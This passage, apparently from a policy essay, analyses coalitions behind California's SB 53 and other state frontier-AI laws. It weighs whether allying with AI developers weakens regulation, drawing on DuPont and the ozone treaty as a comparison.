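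A governor can still veto a popular bill. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), a review for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that Newsom signed many privacy and AI bills in 2025 but vetoed six major technology bills that would have given Californians more protection. The members of a broad alliance also want different things. A union may care most about jobs and a parents' group about chatbots, and neither has much reason to push for rules against the theft of model weights.

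The first two coalitions overlapped in California. SB 53's registered supporters included the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, as well as Anthropic and AI safety organisations. The broader groups made it harder to describe the bill as one company's project, though nothing suggests they prevented any of the cuts.

A third coalition, which helped defeat the ten-year moratorium, formed to defend the states' right to regulate. Its members did not have to agree on any rule for AI, which made the coalition very large but almost useless for writing legislation. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, for example, could oppose the moratorium without supporting anything like SB 53. A bill that overrides only the states' frontier AI laws could easily divide the coalition.

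Safety groups still benefited from it. If the moratorium had passed, states could not have enforced most of the laws that the first two coalitions later won.

### Does a corporate ally limit ambition?

Critics of working with developers argue that campaigners gradually learn to ask only for what their ally will accept. SB 53 offers some support for this, since Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits and Encode accepted part of the industry's argument about whistleblowers. Anthropic had little to lose by leaving the alliance, while the sponsors might have lost the bill.

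A weak first law can also hinder a stronger one. Hochul used California's SB 53 as a ready-made replacement for a stricter bill. Yandle argued more generally that a regulation is the product of a hard-won political bargain, so the groups that gained from it will resist reform. He was writing about the difficulty of removing rules, but companies that have adapted to a mild law may defend it against a stricter one in the same way.

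Supporters of the incremental strategy reply that a first law makes the next one easier. Illinois started from the text of California's law and added audits less than ten months after Newsom signed it. DuPont's history also supports their argument, because governments strengthened the ozone treaty within three years and Congress then regulated products the company had hoped to sell.

Some provisions of SB 53 could help in the same way. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on warnings from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Legislators will therefore have a regular occasion to revisit the law.

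The cuts to incident reporting may leave the reports with so little information that a year with several near misses could look quiet. The ozone treaty grew stronger partly because scientists could measure the damage without relying on DuPont for information. By contrast, the public learned of several serious AI incidents in 2026 because companies chose to disclose them.

The reply is also weaker if developers obtain federal preemption in return for accepting the first rules. DuPont's support for the treaty did not take away Congress's power to strengthen the Clean Air Act, which Congress did in 1990. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken a similar power over disclosure rules from the states, though the sponsors' November plan would let them keep it.
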